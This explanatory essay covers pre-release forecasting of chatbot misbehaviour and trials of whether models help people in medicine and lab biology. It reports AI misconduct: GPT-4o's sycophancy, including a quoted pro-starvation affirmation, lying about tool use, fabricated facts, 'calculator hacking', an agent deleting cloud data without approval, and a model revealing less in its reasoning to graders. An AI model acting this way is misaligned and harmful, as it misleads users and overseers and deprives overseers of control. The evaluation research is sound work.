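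## Forecasting misbehaviour in ChatGPT before release

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it praised and agreed with users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry. ChatGPT's reply included the line "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

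Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets that staff run without users. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update based on the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

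The A/B test failed even though it used real people and real conversations. It measured approval through thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and a flattering answer can win approval. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, so both the training and the test could favour flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

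A new sycophancy test would help with the next sycophantic model, but its score wouldn't show how often users will encounter sycophancy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to forecast such rates and check them against real use. Criterion validity requires this comparison, which most safety benchmarks lack.

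### Replaying real conversations

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace model Y with model X. Researchers draw a random sample of messages that users sent to Y. For each message, they keep only the conversation up to and including it, which they call the prefix. If a user had asked three questions about a rental contract and the sample contained the second, the prefix would be the first question, Y's answer to it and the second question. Model X then writes the next reply.

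An automated audit searches these new replies for previously undescribed kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add any important ones to their list of categories and finalise the grading instructions for each category. A grader then labels the new replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. Williams and colleagues write this share as r(X → Y), the rate when X answers prefixes from Y's conversations. After release, they grade a sample of X's real replies with the same instructions to get the actual rate, r(X).

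The study tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment and help with violent crime. The other nine mostly covered misaligned actions, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, from a two-week window that began a week after its release.

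The method generates only one new reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how a user would react to X's answer or where the conversation would go next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. That may not hold for sycophancy, since OpenAI also admitted in its April 2025 statement that it had paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

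### Challenging Prompts

The main rival forecast came from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's conventional test set of prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI tests the model on them without the deployed system's filters and other safeguards, and publishes the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany major releases.

Challenging Prompts are chosen for their difficulty, so models fail on them far more often than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the prompts about graphic violence, but the grader flagged only 13.7 of every 100,000 real replies for it. The model failed 6.7% of the prompts about sexual content, and the grader flagged 110.2 of every 100,000 real replies. Sexual content was therefore eight times as common as graphic violence in real use, although the test results alone would suggest that violence was the more common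 problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports results on Challenging Prompts, with the warning that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

As with ImageNet, a test can give the wrong level and still put models in the right order. Williams and colleagues therefore used Challenging Prompts in two ways. To forecast the direction of change, they checked whether the new model failed more or fewer of the prompts than its predecessor. To forecast a rate, they fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models:

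log(q) = α log(x) + β

where x is the failure rate on the prompts, q is the real rate, and α and β are constants to estimate. They then put GPT-5.4's failure rate into the equation. Three points are very few for estimating two constants, so this is a weak way to turn a test score into a rate. It may still be better than what most readers of a system card can do, since they don't have the real rates.

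A simpler competing method was to assume that each misbehaviour would be as common in the new model as in the previous one. It covered all 20 categories, whereas Challenging Prompts covered nine kinds of disallowed content.

### Predicting the direction of change

The nine categories of disallowed content and three launches (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) give 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). When Williams and colleagues included the categories that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation was right for 84% of the large changes.

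Three of the five cases that separate the simulation's score of 12 from Challenging Prompts' 7 concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed a tie at every launch, and a tie counted as a wrong answer. Many public benchmarks are uninformative because they are saturated in this way. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. The study shows convincingly that a saturated test can't predict changes, but it provides much less evidence that replaying conversations beats a conventional test that still separates the models.

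The 1.5-times rule also selects cases by how much the real rate changed, which a developer doesn't know when deciding whether to release a model. The developer has to start from the forecast. In 12 of the 27 cases, the simulated rates of the old and new models differed by a factor of at least 1.5. The predicted direction was right in 10 of them, but the real rate changed by that much in only 7. For GPT-5.2, for example, the simulation predicted that help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but the real rate rose by about a quarter. A large forecast change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't reliably predict the size of the real change.

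### Predicting the rate

Forecasting a rate is harder than forecasting a direction. Williams and colleagues measure the error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so if the actual rate is 10, a forecast of 5 or 20 is wrong by a factor of 2. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5.

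Across 60 combinations of category and launch, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because some categories are far more common than others. Sexual content is always far more frequent than praise for extremists, for example, and any forecast that preserves this order will correlate strongly with the actual rates. For the 20 categories of GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of GPT-5.2.

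The table shows the forecasts for nine of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulation | GPT-5.4, Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
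| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | – | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |

For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by

L(p) = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and q is the rate measured after release. A lower score is better, and the best possible forecast is p = q. To compare two methods, they took the difference between their scores in each category and averaged the differences. They then reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counted how often the average came out at least as favourable to the simulation. If neither method is better, each sign is as likely to be plus as minus, so a rare result is evidence of a real advantage.

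The simulation scored better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories. Of the 512 possible combinations of signs for the nine differences, 24 gave an average at least as favourable to the simulation, so p = 0.047. Much of the advantage came from sexual content and from help with non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 had failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7, but the actual rate was 11.4.

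The simulation scored better than a forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Three categories largely determine this result, because the scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours and large errors. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the no-change forecast could not do. But it predicted less than half the actual rate of fabricated facts, which cancelled that gain, and its error on calculator hacking made its average worse still.

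The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This grouping favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in every category of the first group. Williams and colleagues suggest that many rates barely differed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that a fixed bias in the pipeline made the simulation's forecasts less accurate for those categories. A developer could start from the old rate and use the simulation to look for departures from it, though the study doesn't test this combination.

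#### When the team made the forecasts

The team publicly registered its hypotheses and first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the main forecasts without knowing the results, but did not make all of them before release.

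After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in its analysis. One had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. The other, recording GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, had done the same to the no-change forecast. Before the corrections, the simulation had beaten Challenging Prompts in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006). Williams and colleagues say that the corrected result shouldn't count as confirmatory. The forecasts of 6 March did not clearly beat either Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13) or the no-change forecast (p = 0.64). Publishing all three rounds lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the details, which a system card with a single column of scores doesn't allow.

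### Calculator hacking

The largest error was for a behaviour first seen in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

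Two things can make such a forecast wrong. The simulated environment may differ from the real one, for instance in how its tools respond, and people may bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

r(X → Y) / r(X) = [r(X → Y) / r(X → X)] × [r(X → X) / r(X)]

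In the first factor, only the conversations change. In the second, the conversations are X's own and only the environment differs from real use. The two errors can partly cancel. If the change in conversations doubles the estimate and the environment cuts it to a third, the forecast is two thirds of the true rate, so its error looks smaller than the error from either factor alone.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the worst errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. This is encouraging, because engineers can correct their own software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the right prompts are not enough for an accurate forecast,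 since the same model answering the same conversations misbehaved at a different rate on the test system than in ChatGPT.

Conversations change too, even without a new model. In a typical category, the weekly rate varied more while a single model was deployed than it did between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues took prefixes from a long period and now think that the most recent conversations would have been better.

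The audit for new misbehaviour worked better for calculator hacking. The team found the behaviour when they ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before the real release. This is only one success, with a fairly common problem, and the researchers already knew what they hoped to find.

For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The team concludes from this that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than 10 would be about 0.5%. But the conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour with 10 or more cases in the sample, and calculator hacking is the only real evidence for that assumption.

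### Coding agents and later releases

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because a coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, and its next step depends on the results. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools. They gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

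They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave a language model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the additional information, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulations looked realistic to one judge, which the team had used repeatedly while improving the simulator, but not that forecasts for agents are accurate.

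OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) offers some evidence on the accuracy of such forecasts. In a simulation of OpenAI employees' coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, more often than GPT-5.5 took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. However, some of the simulated sessions came from employees' use of an earlier version of Sol, so the forecast did not rest on GPT-5.5 conversations alone. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cited a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

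For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the GPT-5.6 card reports results from both the Challenging Prompts benchmark and a simulation, and they disagree. On Challenging Prompts, the share of safe answers hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and Sol for sexual content (94.4% and 94.8%) but fell from 80.0% to 70.8% for gore. The simulation predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and no other significant increase in disallowed content. OpenAI judged that the rise did not materially change the model's risk. It used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of comparisons, so about one in ten unchanged categories would show a "significant" change by chance. Measured rates for Sol would show which test predicted them better.

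OpenAI was unable to make such a check for GPT-5.5, because after publishing its simulated forecasts it changed its pipeline too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI promises to make the comparison possible in future. It also reports a check that it can run before a release, in which GPT-5.5 answers its own old conversations again and the team compares the simulated rates with the real ones. The simulated rates were off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This check measures how faithful the simulated environment is, but doesn't account for changes in what users ask.

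### Public conversations from WildChat

OpenAI can't share its users' conversations with outside researchers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the method with WildChat, the public collection of conversations that Yu and colleagues used to weight benchmark failures by share of traffic. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The team had each of three GPT-5 models write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

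The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, it was right 63.9% of the time, which is clearly better than a coin toss but too unreliable for choosing between two models on one behaviour. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

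In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand replies from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand, but not to tell whether a new model misbehaves twice as often as the old one.

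The estimates were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, including lying about tools and promising to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. There is reason to be cautious about this multiple, because they also report an average error of only 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, including these six, and the two figures can't come from the same calculation. Larger errors for these six still make sense, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats from before such tools were common. A public collection of recent conversations with agents would be a better basis for outside audits.

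#### Agreement with Petri

WildChat also let Sheahan and Carroll compare 15 models from four developers. They put 10,000 WildChat prompts to the models and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They then compared their ranking with one from Petri, a tool that Anthropic built for auditing models. Petri generates long conversations designed to provoke serious failures, such as deception or attempts to escape oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which had a correlation of 0.973 and ordered only 2 of the 55 pairs of models differently.

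This is surprising, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and some consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency to behave well that carries over to dangerous situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals, and much less on the rare and serious failures Anthropic built it to find. In that case, the agreement is weak evidence of how models behave when the stakes are high. They don't know which is right.

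A third possibility is that both rankings mainly reflect how new a model is. Both show similar trends over time, and if newer models generally do better on two tests, the tests will agree even if they measure different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would help settle this. The judge was also an OpenAI model and may have favoured the company's own models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias.

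Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. The two rankings here may agree almost perfectly because each combines many faults into one overall score. Both rankings come from tests, and nobody has compared either with the real rates of misbehaviour in products from all four developers.

### When a test of this kind predicts use

The results suggest that a useful forecast needs recent conversations from the product in question, since the errors were larger with WildChat. It also needs a test system that behaves like the real one, as the calculator hacking forecast showed most clearly. The graders have to stay the same before and after release, or nobody can tell a change in behaviour from a change in measurement.

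Forecasting also depends on measuring the right behaviour. The 20 categories don't include sycophancy itself. The two closest are emotional reliance, which covers encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, and a mental health category for replies that reinforce delusions or mania. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low in both. The forecast for emotional reliance was 10.6 against an actual 32.1, and the forecast for mental health was 3.1 against 5.2. Repeating the old rates would have been more accurate. In a simulation of the April 2025 update, the audit for new misbehaviour might have caught the flattery. But a forecast restricted to the listed categories could have missed much of it, as OpenAI's earlier tests did.

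Using one grader throughout makes the rates comparable but can hide the grader's errors. A grader that misses half of all harassment will do so both before and after release, so the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore predicts how often GPT-5 Thinking will flag a reply, not how often users come to harm. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that its judge for fabricated facts is less precise than the others. For misaligned behaviour, the graders also rely on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so part of the fall in flags for Astra could be because its reasoning reveals less.

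The forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The team used conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and API traffic. People with something to hide may well prefer temporary chats, which would make the measured rates too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

All of the data, graders and real rates come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without its logs. The Decoder reported the 92% and 54% figures in *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, but it did not check them independently and left out the comparison with the no-change forecast. Another developer could test whether the method works for other models by running the same study on its own conversations, though a check by an independent auditor with access to the logs would be more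 convincing.

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing even one case. Williams and colleagues propose sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but they haven't yet done this.

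Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A model may answer the same prompt safely thousands of times before it gives a harmful answer. They use importance sampling, which draws rare outcomes more often and gives each one less weight in the result. Their method estimates the risk for any given prompt, but someone still has to find the dangerous prompts, and people may ask a more capable model for things that appear in no earlier conversation.

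## Model answers and human results: trials in medicine and laboratory biology

OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour cover only the text that a model writes. Many claims based on benchmark scores are about what people achieve with that text. For example, a model that passes medical exams seems likely to help patients, and one that answers virology questions better than virologists seems likely to help someone make a dangerous virus. Researchers can test such a claim with a randomised controlled trial, in which participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model. With enough participants, the groups should be alike on average except in their access to the model, so a clear difference in their results shows what the model contributed.

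Two trials of this kind appeared in February 2026, one on medical advice and one on laboratory biology. In both, people who used models with good test results did no better on the main measures than people without the models.

### The Oxford medical trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they had fallen ill at home. Each participant read a scenario that described symptoms, such as a persistent headache, and gave details of the patient's life and medical history, some of them irrelevant. Participants then chose one of five options for care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

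Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right kind of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition from their combined list.

The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups talked to a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, and the team collected 600 responses per group.

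The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%.

Bean and colleagues summarise both results as no better than the control group's, but the groups with models were clearly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times theirs (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate somewhat under half. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the kind of care. About 43% of all answers to that question were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people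 in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The fall from 95% to under 35% probably exaggerates how much accuracy dropped when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, and wrong conditions carried no penalty, so a model that lists several possibilities has a better chance than a person who writes down one. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick a single option. The gap on that question was at least 12 percentage points on average, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

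### Where users lost the right answer

The transcripts show at which point the relevant conditions dropped out.

| Model | Alone, named a relevant condition | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Relevant conditions listed per participant response (95% interval for the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
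| None (control group) | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

When participants described the problem in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points less often than when the models were given the full scenario. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations did. Part of this second drop occurred because participants listed few conditions in their answers. But many participants did not use a correct suggestion that was on their screen.

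Participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in the end, 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The order of the models changes from column to column. Llama 3 did best when tested without users, Command R+ most often mentioned a relevant condition to a participant, and GPT-4o's users listed more relevant conditions than users of the other models. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but the trial is no evidence that the model that scores best without users will be the most helpful to them.

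Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one received the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

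Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so a doctor interviews them. Exam questions don't test skill at interviewing, because the question writer has already chosen the facts the candidate needs.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the trial's results. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. For each of the three models and ten scenarios, they compared the model's accuracy on the matching questions with the success of the participants who had used it for that scenario, giving 30 comparisons.

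The models' exam accuracy exceeded the participants' success rate at naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and at choosing care in 26. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the participants' results, but this finding is less certain because some topics had very few questions. Tinnitus had only 6, so a single answer moved the score by 17 points, and noise that large can hide a real correlation.

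The team also had GPT-4o play a patient without medical knowledge and consult each of the three models ten times about each scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right care in 57.3%, so they also did much better than people. Their choices were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

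The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. A perfect match would have a slope of 1, meaning that people did 10 points better wherever simulated patients did 10 points better. The three models' slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing care. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which is essentially no relationship.

OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT was far more successful at its own task than the medical simulation was. One likely reason is that it used real people's messages, including their omissions. The medical simulation had to generate the patient's messages and final decision, the steps where people lost most of the information.

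The trial is itself a proxy for real medical use. The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, and the scenarios covered common conditions whose symptoms many people know. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it's unclear whether users will benefit. The trial shows that a good exam score isn't enough to establish that a chatbot helps patients, but it doesn't show that the chatbots of 2026 fail to help them.

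### Biology tests on which models beat experts

In biology, a high score can be alarming, because the same knowledge that helps a medical researcher could help someone make a biological weapon. For some years, AI companies could cite benchmarks on which models scored below human experts as evidence against this danger. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that argument stopped working in 2025, when models overtook the experts on most of these benchmarks.

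The best-known case is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what went wrong in virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models tasks that need both biology and software tools, and the leading models match or exceed experts on these too.

Such results come from models working alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether people without training can use this ability. They gave 57 novices tasks from eight biology benchmarks to solve with either several leading models or the internet alone. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert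 results. The experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

As in the medical trial, the models often did better alone than with people. But the novices who used models in this study still did far better than the control group, so relying on a person to use a model's answers doesn't always cancel the benefit. One reason may be that participants could submit a model's answer almost unchanged, whereas in a laboratory someone has to carry it out.

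### The novice laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked in a laboratory near Boston for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

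Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had received four hours of training in using language models. The participants attempted five tasks that served as proxies for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to work out for themselves how to do each one. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

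Hong and colleagues chose the main outcome in advance, which was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) completed them. The risk ratio, which is the first success rate divided by the second, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The true effect of the models could therefore range from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

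The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. When planning the trial, the team had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

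#### The estimate of 1.4 times

After the trial, the team combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The model assumes that the tasks are related, so evidence from one can inform the estimate for another, and it allows for differences in skill between participants. The team estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range, given the model's assumptions.

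If 20% of novices succeed at a task using only the internet, the central estimate implies that 28% would succeed with a language model, with an interval from 15% to 52%. That range includes a modest benefit, no benefit and a lower success rate, although the analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the model helps. The model is unlikely to raise the success rate to much more than 2.6 times the rate with the internet alone.

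The team chose the analysis that produced the figure of 1.42 after seeing how few people had finished, so the figure is less convincing than a result for an outcome chosen beforehand. The analysis also extends the findings from five tasks to tasks that nobody in the trial attempted, which works only if those tasks resemble the five tested.

Other results from the trial also suggest a small benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend. This is a reasonable reading, but the 21 steps are not independent evidence, since someone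 who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones.

### Overstated benefit and overstated danger

In medicine, the models' test results overstated the benefit to users. The trial measured its main outcomes in 2,400 responses and found that model users were clearly worse at naming conditions. The biology benchmarks may have overstated the danger from novices, but the evidence for this is weaker because the biology trial had only nine successes and could easily have missed a benefit from using a model.

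Fewer people in the trial completed the core tasks than experts had forecast. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. When 65 of the forecasters later learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

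Claims of safety in the two fields also require different statistics. A health service that wants to offer a chatbot to everyone needs to know how well ordinary patients do with it, which the medical trial measured. Someone assessing the danger of biological weapons cares less about the typical novice than about the few people who are most determined and most skilled at getting answers from a model. Averages from paid volunteers can hide those people, and nobody in the laboratory trial had years to practise. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

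The trial also left out parts of a real attempt. Participants received all the materials and equipment, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A novice who succeeded at every task would still not have shown that they could complete the whole project alone.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One common explanation for the gap between the benchmarks and the biology trial is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, better answers from models will help novices only a little.

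Another explanation is that the novices received bad answers. Experts write benchmark questions in precise terms and include the relevant details. A novice may leave out something essential and fail to notice when the reply is wrong. In the trial, models often gave incorrect recommendations for the cloning task, which includes a planning stage that people can do entirely on a computer.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. The paper analyses the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on that planning stage. The original trial had recorded 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task. This suggested that most had a sound plan but lacked the skill to carry it out.

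The notebooks show that many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 people followed a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of all 56. Planning errors therefore explain many of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

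Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. This makes it more plausible that a new trial would show a larger benefit. But the findings are evidence only about the quality of the advice, and the medical trial showed how much can go wrong even when a model gives good advice.

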